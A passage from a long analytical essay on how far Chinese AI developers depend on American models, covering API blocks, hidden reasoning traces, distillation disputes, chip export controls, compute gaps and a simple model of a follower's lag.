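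Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China* argues that the block had limited impact because many Chinese firms already ran their OpenAI-based services on overseas sites to avoid China's approval process for AI websites.

Chinese AI companies treated the block as a chance to win customers. Chen reports in *Tech war* that Zhipu promised 150 million free tokens and training courses to developers who switched, and that Baidu, Alibaba and Moonshot made similar offers. On social media, though, developers doubted that Chinese models could immediately replace OpenAI's. Lu notes that by putting up with VPNs and unreliable connections, developers showed how much better they thought the American models were.

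The Chinese record then rose by nearly 16 points a year. It had risen slightly faster between September 2023 and June 2024, at about 18 points a year, but from a much lower starting point. So there is no sign that the block held Chinese developers back. This is little evidence of what a complete cut-off would do, because Chinese researchers kept using American models. The Shanghai team trained Qwen on o1's answers four months after the block began.

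Pandaily thought Chinese developers should worry more about American companies closing their open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama. That was a reasonable concern in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B scored 129.0 and the best Chinese model 125.3. It matters much less now that the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

### Hiding the reasoning

When OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning but not the full text. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists "competitive advantage" among the reasons, along with user experience and the option of monitoring the model's unedited thoughts. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other developers training on the reasoning. OpenAI also initially limited API access to o1 to customers who had spent at least $1,000 on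 its API.

DeepSeek released its R1 model 130 days later, with its full reasoning visible and a mathematics score close to o1's. Hiding o1's reasoning gave OpenAI only a few months before a foreign developer had a similar model, and anyone could then study R1's reasoning instead. Like the R1-Zero experiment, this suggests that a strong developer can build a reasoning model without a large supply of American reasoning traces. It is weaker evidence about whether developers depend on American models in general, because they could still buy o1's answers.

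o1's reasoning had never been public, so there is also no earlier period to compare with. Gemini 2.5 Pro is closer to a real withdrawal. Google released it in March 2025 with its raw reasoning visible and later replaced the reasoning with summaries, which angered developers who had used the reasoning to debug their applications (VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*). But R1 was already available by then. Its May 2025 update scored 142.0, compared with 144.6 for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so developers who wanted reasoning traces could get them from a free model that was almost as capable.

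Even so, American reasoning traces seem to have kept some of their value. Lambert says that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It also alleged that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract hidden reasoning (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). If OpenAI is right, a leading Chinese developer still thought these traces worth pursuing two years after o1, even though it could have taken all the reasoning it wanted from open models.

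### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled firms

Anthropic didn't sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies could still buy access through subsidiaries elsewhere, such as in Singapore. In September 2025, Anthropic barred any company more than half owned by firms from China or another unsupported country, wherever the company operated, and gave distillation as one of its reasons.

Over the next six months, the Chinese record rose by only 3.4 points. This is the one result in the table that looks like an effect of losing access. But between Kimi K2.5 in late January 2026 and Kimi K3 in mid-July, with the ban still in force, the record rose by nine points, a rate of almost 20 a year.

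Strong dependence could explain both periods if the ban worked at first and progress recovered once Chinese companies had found ways around it. Anthropic's figures show heavy traffic from Alibaba in spring 2026, which is consistent with the second part of this explanation. But Anthropic's published totals don't show how much traffic Chinese companies sent in autumn 2025, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it fell after the ban.

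There are simpler explanations too. Kimi K3, which accounts for almost four of the nine points, is a much larger model than Moonshot's earlier ones. The slow half-year may also not have been so slow. The 90% intervals for Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2.5 overlap slightly, so the true gain could have been anything from almost nothing to more than the usual six points.

### Three short closures in 2026

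In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to selected organisations, including partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. Those with access seem to have gained a lot from it. Bogaart and colleagues report that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

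Foreign developers could learn from the announcement what Mythos could do, but they couldn't train on its answers. This didn't last long enough to be a good test. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, and it scores 161.7, about the same as the estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview. Within the month, any developer who could get past OpenAI's restrictions could train on the answers of an equally capable model.

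The second closure has come closest so far to a halt in releases. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

Chinese companies released strong models during those 19 days. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code came out on the day of the withdrawal and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 four days later. GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark, according to *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026). But both companies must have done nearly all the work before the withdrawal, so these releases don't show that the withdrawal had no effect. GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored less than one point below Anthropic's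 highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, also stayed on sale.

Anthropic may have better evidence in its logs. Its published count for Alibaba is a single total for May to July. Daily figures would show whether the traffic stopped on 12 June, moved to older Claude models or came back on 1 July, and therefore how much Alibaba valued the newest models.

Lawfare also reports that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Foreign developers probably lost little from this. Epoch AI dates the release to 9 July and scores the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 161.1, slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro.

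### Kimi K3 and the time it takes to learn from a model

Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, 37 days after Claude Fable 5. Its developers probably had less time than that to learn from Fable 5, which was almost certainly one of the two models that Anthropic withdrew in June. If so, Fable 5 was on sale for only 18 of those 37 days, three before the withdrawal and 15 after it returned.

The White House accused Moonshot of using Fable to improve K3, and said the company had built a sophisticated platform for copying Fable while evading detection (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). Several researchers replied that there was no evidence for the claim (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

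Even if Moonshot collected answers from Fable, K3 may not have benefited much from them. A period of 37 days would have left little time for the long post-training that has to follow, and 18 days makes it still less likely that Fable improved K3. The argument is stronger for GLM-5.2, which came out a week after Fable 5.

K3 therefore got within about five points of Fable 5 with little or no help from it. This is evidence that Chinese developers can approach the latest American model without copying it. It doesn't show that they could do so without any American models. When K3 came out, GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores four points more than K3, had been on sale for 12 weeks, and Claude Opus 4.7 for 13. Anthropic also says that Moonshot was collecting Claude's answers in those months.

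K3 scored 157.3 points and Opus 4.7 scored 155.9, a difference well within the margin of error. If Opus 4.7 was the main Claude teacher, K3 did about as well as its teacher. That would be surprising if K3 had learned mainly by imitating Claude.

K3's timing also helps to explain why the short closures of 2026 had no visible effect. If a developer needs months to turn a teacher model's answers into a finished model, a 19-day cut-off would be almost undetectable in release dates or scores, and even a permanent one would take months to show. Answers from Fable 5 came too late for K3, but Lambert thinks they could help later Chinese models, which might include Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

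Fedasiuk supports sanctions against Chinese companies that extract American models' outputs by fraud, but he thinks ending the practice would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. As one example of a homegrown ability, he cites Moonshot's work on agent swarms, in which many copies of a model divide up a job.

### The delay to GLM-5.5

The strongest evidence that losing access hurts is a Reuters report from 26 November 2026, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Two unnamed people said Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had missed the date. One of them partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

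Another person, familiar with Moonshot, said safeguards had slowed its work too. Constantin reports that Moonshot had turned to distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. Zhipu, Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters.

These accounts are more persuasive than an American company's accusation because they come from people who know the Chinese developers' work, and Chinese companies have little to gain from admitting that they relied on distillation. They also describe a slowdown, whereas Anthropic's figures cover only requests. But the claim about GLM-5.5 comes from one unnamed person, who said the safeguards were only part of the cause.

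Zhipu also had other reasons to be late. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the company's existing base model, and a developer can easily underestimate how long such a large increase will take. New American limits on renting computing power abroad are less likely to have caused the missed date, because they took effect only on 19 November. But they will make any further delay harder to interpret, since Reuters' source said they could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

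Before those limits, the delay seems to have been about a month. Three days before the Reuters article, the Chinese financial news site Yicai reported that Zhipu's management expected to release GLM-5.5 in December (吕 (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*). Even if the safeguards caused the whole delay, a month is short compared with a lag of three to five months behind American models. One late model also doesn't show that the company's progress has slowed.

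In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4 to subscribers of its coding service on 23 November, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Zhipu built the model on its existing base of about 750 billion parameters but says a new design lets it match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion. Yicai calls the design a Loop Transformer. Such a model passes text through some of its layers several times, so it does more computation without needing more parameters.

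If Zhipu's own claim is right, the company made up for some of the delay with a better network design, which it couldn't have learned from Claude's answers. But a more efficient model is not necessarily as good as GLM-5.5 would have been.

Moonshot's behaviour can support either side. It looked for new American teacher models when it lost the old ones, so it evidently values them. But it found replacements, so restrictions by one or two companies are much weaker than a joint stop by all of them. No past restriction has closed every leading American model to foreign developers at once.

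Moonshot's results had not suffered by autumn either. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on another index, which suggests a score of about 164. If that is right, the Chinese record rose by almost seven points in the 14 weeks after K3, about twice the usual pace. But Moonshot may have trained K3.1 Pro on answers it collected before the safeguards improved, so the next generation of Chinese models will be a better test.

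### When the frontier stood still

The best American model also hardly improved for almost a year after GPT-4, which scored 126.2 on the ECI in March 2023. The next American model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 in February 2024. Nobody restricted access during that time, but foreign developers had no better American model to learn from. If US providers stopped releasing new models but kept selling existing ones, one effect would be similar.

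| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2023 | GPT-4 (126.2) | Qwen-14B (112.6) | 14 |
| 2 November 2023 | GPT-4 (126.2) | Yi-34B (117.0) | 9 |
| 7 May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (127.6) | DeepSeek-V2 (124.6) | 3 |
| 19 September 2024 | o1-mini (136.6) | Qwen2.5-72B (129.1) | 8 |

Chinese models gained 12 points between September 2023 and May 2024, or about 19 a year. This is faster than the 12 points a year they have gained since R1, even though American models improved much more quickly in the later period. So a follower can improve without the leader continuing to improve. France's Mistral caught up in the same way, rising from 111.8 in September 2023 to 127.5 in July 2024.

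But the period ended before any Chinese model had passed GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2 scored 1.6 points lower, a difference small enough that the two may have been equal. Qwen2.5-72B was the first Chinese model with a clearly higher score than GPT-4, but by the time it came out, OpenAI had released o1-mini and the gap between American and Chinese models had widened again. So during this time, no Chinese developer had to improve its models without a better one to follow.

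Passing a leader may well be harder than catching up. While Chinese developers were behind GPT-4, they knew that its level was attainable, and they could test the model and train on its answers. American companies also kept publishing useful open models, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3. A developer at the front has to discover for itself which methods will work next, and it has no stronger model to test and train on. The early Chinese gains were also easier because they started from a low level. Qwen-14B was small, and Alibaba could expect a much larger model trained by known methods to score higher.

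But the failure to pass GPT-4 in this period is not evidence that Chinese developers couldn't have done it. Anthropic had far better access to chips and American researchers, and it still took almost a year to pass GPT-4 by 0.3 points. A longer plateau would have been more informative, but there hasn't been one. Bogaart and colleagues found that the second-longest lead on the index, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. Chinese developers have taken at least four months to match each American record since GPT-4 that they have caught up with.

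## What limits foreign developers apart from access to American models?

A shortage of computing power could slow Chinese progress more than restrictions on American models, which have had little visible effect so far. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That is a ratio of about seven to one. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* gives the same ratio, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one.

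Analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would give the same processing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of China's total that two colleagues made independently. Counting chips gave about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and adding up the work that Chinese AI systems do gave about 2.8 million. The first figure is roughly 16% of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI (2026), a yearly survey of AI. That share is probably higher than Epoch AI's 10% partly because it includes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

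The compute gap is wider at individual sites, which matter for the largest training runs. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's biggest AI data centres, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*). Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) puts this at roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

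### Chip controls and rented computing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025 it began to allow sales of one fairly strong chip, Nvidia's H200. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 have reached China.

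Chinese companies have got around US export controls by smuggling chips and renting them in other countries. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Renting was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and others. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

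A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets the renting of computing power. The bureau that issued it says companies should not be able to get around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that are networked to work as one are counted together.

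The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a rating of nearly 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. Even Olmo 3, a fairly small model, took 1,024 to train. Without a licence, a Chinese company could rent enough chips for experiments but not for a large training run.

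Data centres that already supply more than this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, so the rule has probably not removed much capacity yet. But it could greatly limit growth. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported a forecast that Chinese use of foreign clouds would rise from 1 million H100-equivalents this year to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

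The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses access to overseas computing. That delay would be far longer than the month or so by which Zhipu's GLM-5.5 had slipped before the rule, but the figure is a forecast from unnamed people and assumes a complete loss of access. If each release brought the same gain as before, Moonshot's pace of improvement would halve. The pace might fall by less, because Moonshot can release smaller updates in between, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro 14 weeks after K3. Moonshot may also have advanced chips in China. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents indicating that it rents banned Nvidia servers there, though Moonshot disputes them.

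### What Chinese-made chips can supply

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. The table gives estimates by Epoch AI for 2026.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced or sold | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Low-precision speed of a leading chip (trillion operations a second) | 2,000 (Ascend 950) | 13,500 (B300) |
| Memory bandwidth of a leading chip | 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |
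| Approximate price of that chip | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate, that Huawei will make 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States this year. Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, where the two chips offer about the same amount per dollar. Bandwidth often limits how fast a trained model generates answers, so Chinese chips are more competitive for running models than for training them.

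The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Half of Huawei's chips this year, the Ascend 950PRs, don't use it. Huawei designed them mainly for reading users' prompts, one stage of running a finished model. About 430,000 others use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if smuggled memory in 2028 came to ten times China's own supply, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

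TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, reports that Chinese chips are on track to take nearly 90% of China's high-end chip market this year. The share is that high mostly because China can legally buy few foreign chips, so it doesn't show that China is close to self-sufficient.

Training a large model on Chinese chips seems possible. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says Chinese chips have begun to power training runs, though Epoch AI describes their software as buggy and badly documented and expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for training. Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. Excluding the 950PRs, Huawei's output this year would fill 15 clusters of that size, so China can probably make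 enough chips for some large training runs. The shortage would be worst for running experiments and serving customers, which the same chips would also have to do for the whole country.

### Can a developer with less compute keep up?

Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference, even though they can use compute more efficiently. An efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders. If a new technique doubles what every chip can do, the leaders still have a tenfold advantage.

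On this view, smaller developers have no overall advantage in inventing new methods. They have little compute, which gives them a reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, and a failed experiment wastes less compute than it would at a company with a much larger training run. But most research compute goes on experiments, including tests of whether an idea still works at larger scale, and the leaders can run more of them. Some inventions also become more valuable as compute grows, which is why the companies with the most chips gained the most from the Transformer.

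Copying American models takes time. Even a developer that fully understood a new model on its release day would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leaders would keep improving theirs in the meantime. Epoch AI expects distillation to help more, but not enough to make up for a tenfold gap.

The record since 2023 fits part of this argument. Chinese developers have neither caught up nor fallen steadily further behind. Nathan Lambert also expects the American companies to pull clearly ahead, but in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) he is surprised that the best closed models haven't increased their margin over open ones, given the difference in compute. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the lag hasn't changed much because the ratio of American to Chinese compute hasn't either.

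A constant ratio can produce a constant lag because the follower's position keeps improving. Suppose its compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the global average since 2022 according to Stanford HAI, and better methods make each chip go three times as far. Its effective compute then grows about tenfold a year. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it will reach the leader's present position in 12 months. In general, the lag in years is

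ln(R) / ln(G)

where R is the leader's advantage in compute and G is the yearly growth in the follower's effective compute. If distillation reduced a tenfold disadvantage to 2.5-fold, the lag would be about five months, close to Kimi K3's. The threefold gain from better methods is only an assumption, and the formula treats capability as if it depended on nothing but effective compute, so the close match could be a coincidence. The formula does show why having much less compute leads to a delay more naturally than to a ceiling.

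Falling costs support the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, something the leader can do today would cost a tenth as much in just under 11 months. The estimate covers the cost of running a model, such as the price per question on a science test. The cost of training one may fall more slowly. Lower running costs still help a developer short of chips, because reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model on practice tasks.

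The size of individual training runs is a poor guide to the lag. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a working paper for a US congressional commission, compares the largest runs of 2025. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 1.5 × 10²⁵, a ratio of 33. The formula would convert that ratio into a lag of 18 months, about twice as long as China took to match any American record of that year. Epoch AI points out that Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, which explains part of the discrepancy.

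Foreign developers may also find it harder to keep up than they have so far. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap could widen over the next two or three years, as American companies open data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each. Those companies can also use more copies of better models in their own research. Tang Jie, who heads Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening.

### Methods from Chinese laboratories

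Chinese developers have responded to the chip shortage with their own methods, the best known of which change attention, the way a model uses earlier text. In a Transformer, each token has a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. To process a new token, the model compares that token's query with every earlier key, then averages the earlier values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. It keeps all the keys and values in memory to avoid recomputing them, and for long texts they can need more memory than the chip has.

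DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the keys and values that a model stores for each token. In DeepSeek-V3, each layer does 128 comparisons in parallel, and each one uses a key and a value of 128 numbers. An ordinary design would store 2 × 128 × 128, or 32,768 numbers, for every token in every layer. MLA stores a 512-number summary and 64 numbers that record the token's position. Across V3's 61 layers, at two bytes a number, a text of 100,000 tokens would take about 400 gigabytes with the ordinary design and 7 with MLA. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. Many other models already save memory by sharing keys and values between comparisons, so MLA's advantage over them is smaller.

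The model doesn't have to unpack the summaries to use them. If c is a stored summary and U is the learned matrix that would turn it back into a key, the comparison with a query q is

q · (Uc) = (Uᵀq) · c

so the model can transform the query once and compare it directly with every summary.

MLA saves memory, but the model still compares each new token with all the earlier ones. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which the company added in late 2025, reduces that work. A small network called the indexer first gives every earlier token a rough relevance score, which takes little computation. Full attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, or 1.6% of a 128,000-token text. DeepSeek first trained the indexer to imitate the weights that full attention produced, then trained the whole model to work with the selected tokens. The method avoids much of the computation but not all of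 it, because the indexer still has to process the entire text.

Other developers have taken up both methods. Moonshot used MLA in Kimi K2, and Chan (2026) says Zhipu has adopted the sparse version. Moonshot has since developed a hybrid in which most layers keep a fixed-size running summary instead of a store that grows with the text. Chan says it can handle a million tokens with much less compute and memory. Luong says DeepSeek's R1 also helped make mixture-of-experts models standard among leading open models. These models, which DeepSeek didn't invent, use only some of their parameters for each token.

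These methods all modify Google's Transformer, but that design will stay public whatever American companies do next. Chinese companies now borrow improvements from one another, which suggests their technical progress would not depend only on new American papers.

### Talent, money and human experts

China trains many AI researchers but struggles to match American pay. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. According to Freedom Frequency, Chinese researchers also move to the United States because they can use much more compute there. The chip shortage therefore makes it harder for China to keep its researchers.

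Money may become a tighter limit than either. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Luong cites an estimate that four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI investment in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers, though another estimate for China was as high as $98 billion. Chinese companies also charge little for their models. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much as GPT-5.2, which had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. Local governments subsidise the industry, including by cutting some data centres' power bills by up to half.

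Lambert expects Chinese open-weight developers to be the first to have trouble raising funds, possibly before the end of 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. If US providers stopped releasing models, this problem could ease, since customers abroad would need another supplier. But serving those customers would take chips that the developers need for training.

More customers would bring better training data as well. Lambert thinks that when people use coding agents such as Claude Code at work, the American companies get realistic tasks that rivals can't easily obtain. Foreign developers could replace some of this data, and some of what a teacher model provides, by paying human experts. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. If each example took an expert an hour, 400 people could write that many in a year. At $30 an hour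 this would cost $24 million, about 4% of the $619 million that MiniMax raised when it listed in Hong Kong.

Human experts would be a poor substitute for a model that answers millions of requests. At ten minutes each, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would take about 12,600 people working for a year. Experts also rarely write out their reasoning at the length that models do. They would probably be most useful for writing new tasks, with grading criteria, for the developer's own model to practise on.

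### Developers outside both countries

Developers elsewhere have even less compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 Europe will own about 5% of the world's compute, China 15% and all other countries outside the United States 11%. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* puts operating capacity at the start of 2026 at 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 123,000 in Europe, which is one and a half times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus. The US figure is far lower than Epoch AI's data imply, so the count probably leaves a lot out, but the ratio of 11 to one gives a rough idea of how far Europe is behind.

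France's Mistral, once ahead of every Chinese developer, is the clearest example of a foreign developer falling behind. It can buy Nvidia chips legally, and the November rule adds no licence requirement for France. It therefore more likely fell behind because it lacked money for compute than because of any restriction on chips or models.

Under the rule, South Korea and Japan also face no new requirement. The Gulf states still need licences for advanced chips, and Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need them too. Qualifying American companies in those five countries are exempt, which could leave local developers with less access to chips than nearby American data centres.

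SK Telecom in South Korea and the K2 Team in Abu Dhabi have shown that national projects can train large models from scratch, though not yet the best ones. The K2 Team borrowed designs from Chinese companies, and Chan reports that teams "from Japan to Africa" build on Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models. For many of these developers, Chinese companies are already a more important source of weights and methods than American ones.

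### Chinese open weights as a substitute

A Chinese model can replace an American one as a teacher, as it did for the American company Thinking Machines. The company pretrained its own base model, Inkling, then used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start supervised fine-tuning, according to Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms rule out using GPT or Claude this way, whereas K2.5 was a lawful source. Developers in France or South Korea could do the same, and would lose nothing if Claude became unavailable.

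Inkling shows that a Chinese teacher model can be used to start training a new model, but not how good the new model can become. Sequoia, an investment firm, thinks distillation mainly shortens the last, expensive step from a strong base model to one near the frontier. Some of the ability of Chinese models may have come from American ones, so if American releases ended, Chinese developers would have to make any further gains through their own work.

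Developers can also build on Chinese models instead of American ones. Qwen's share of new fine-tuned versions of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to figures Sequoia cites. Meta's Llama had been the usual choice.

This substitute would last only as long as Chinese developers kept releasing open models. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed limiting overseas access to advanced models, including unreleased ones, though they have announced no final policy. Companies may also stop for commercial reasons, and Alibaba has already withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. Lambert thinks the supply of open models depends entirely on whether releasing them makes business sense.

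If only China stopped releasing open weights, developers elsewhere could turn to American ones, such as Amazon's somewhat weaker Ergo. If both countries stopped, developers in Europe, South Korea, Japan and the Gulf would keep the models they had downloaded but would get no better ones to build on or learn from. They would have to pay for improvements they now get free, with a small fraction of the compute that American and Chinese developers have. Lambert expects some other government would eventually train and publish a strong model if the United States banned open models, because training one near the frontier costs little compared with running it for large numbers of users.

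Chinese developers would be better placed, because they have more chips and several strong companies. A ban on overseas access could leave them free to share weights and methods at home. But if they stopped publishing altogether, each would also lose access to the others' advances, such as DeepSeek's sparse attention, which Zhipu adopted.

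## Would development stall if American providers stopped releasing models?

Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones for about two years. That is equally consistent with total dependence on American releases and with no dependence. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make a related point about plans to slow AI development. They think the important question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down, which depends on how much of China's capability is homegrown and how much comes from the United States. A simple model of the gap shows why the lag alone can't answer that question.

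### A model of a follower

Suppose Chinese developers gain g ECI points a year through their own work. They also gain k points a year for every point by which the best available American model is ahead, because a stronger model is a better teacher and reveals more about what is possible. Their yearly pace is then

g + k × gap

If the gap stays at 6 points while both sides gain 14 points a year, then g + 6k = 14, and g could be anything from 0 to 14. If g is 14, k is zero and Chinese developers gain nothing from American models. If g is 7, k is about 1.17 and half of their progress comes from American models. If g is 0, k is about 2.33 and all of their progress comes from American models. In every case, the lag stays at about five months for as long as American companies keep releasing better models.

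The cases separate once the public frontier stops moving. If American companies leave their existing models on sale, the gap shrinks, and so does the help that Chinese developers get. They pass the frontier after

ln(1 + 6k/g) / k

years, or after 6/14 of a year if k is zero. From then on they have no stronger model to learn from, and their pace is g. If American companies also withdraw their existing models, k drops to zero immediately and Chinese developers must cover the 6 points at g a year. The gains in the table assume that existing models stay on sale.

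| Own progress (g) | Gain in first six months | Gain in first year | Gain in second year | Time to pass the frontier | Time to pass without existing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 7.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 5 months | 5 months |
| 7 points a year | 5.3 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 7 months | 10 months |
| 3 points a year | 4.6 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 10 months | 2 years |
| 0 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 0.5 | never | never (progress stops at once) |

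These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The times grow in proportion to the starting gap. If the gap is now about 10 points, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's likely score suggests, the time in the second row rises from seven months to 12.

Six months after a freeze, completely independent developers would be only three points ahead of completely dependent ones. Individual ECI scores are uncertain by about that much, so it would probably take a year or more to tell the two cases apart. Data from the year after GPT-4 doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models cut the gap from 14 points to three in about seven months while the frontier hardly moved, which could have resulted from independent progress of 19 points a year or from no independent progress and a k of about 2.5.

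### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that help from American models takes effect immediately, but a developer needs months to turn their answers into a finished model. With that delay included, Chinese progress would continue at its old pace for a while after American releases stopped, then slow more abruptly.

It also assumes that a teacher is useless once the student has caught up with it. Experiments contradict this, since a weaker model sometimes taught better than a stronger one. Developers could also keep using an old American model to clean data or grade answers. A follower with g = 0 might therefore move slightly past a frozen frontier, though it would soon run out of things to learn.

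The biggest omission is that g could change. It would fall if foreign developers found it harder to work without a leader to follow, or if chip limits tightened. It would rise if those developers gained the customers and training data that American companies had given up.

The split between g and k also differs from the one tilmanr and Schaeffer draw. Their list of what China gets from the United States includes smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and returning researchers, as well as distillation and the use of American models. Smuggled chips don't depend on model releases, so they would count towards g if releases stopped. Some of China's progress could therefore come from the United States and still continue after American releases ended.

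### A foreign cut-off

If American companies refused foreign customers but kept releasing models at home, the frontier would keep advancing. Chinese developers would still get some help through resellers, published results and whatever American users post online. If the cut-off halved k, Chinese progress would slow at first. With g at 7, Chinese models would gain about 11 points in the first year instead of 14. As the gap widened, Chinese developers would have more to learn from, so the gap would settle at 12 points, or about ten months, and both sides would again gain 14 points a year.

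A cut-off that let some help through would therefore lengthen the lag without causing a lasting stall. To slow Chinese progress permanently, American companies would have to end nearly all the help. The gap would then widen by 14 − g points every year.

Current forecasts for China also describe a longer lag. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cites a forecast lag of up to nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. That is close to the ten months in the example, but the two figures are not directly comparable because much of the forecast delay would come from a shortage of chips.

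A cut-off aimed only at China would cost American companies little money, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic officially sells its models there. A cut-off covering every foreign country would lose them customers and push developers in Europe, South Korea and the Gulf towards Chinese open-weight models, which many of them already use.

### A release stop and the money for compute

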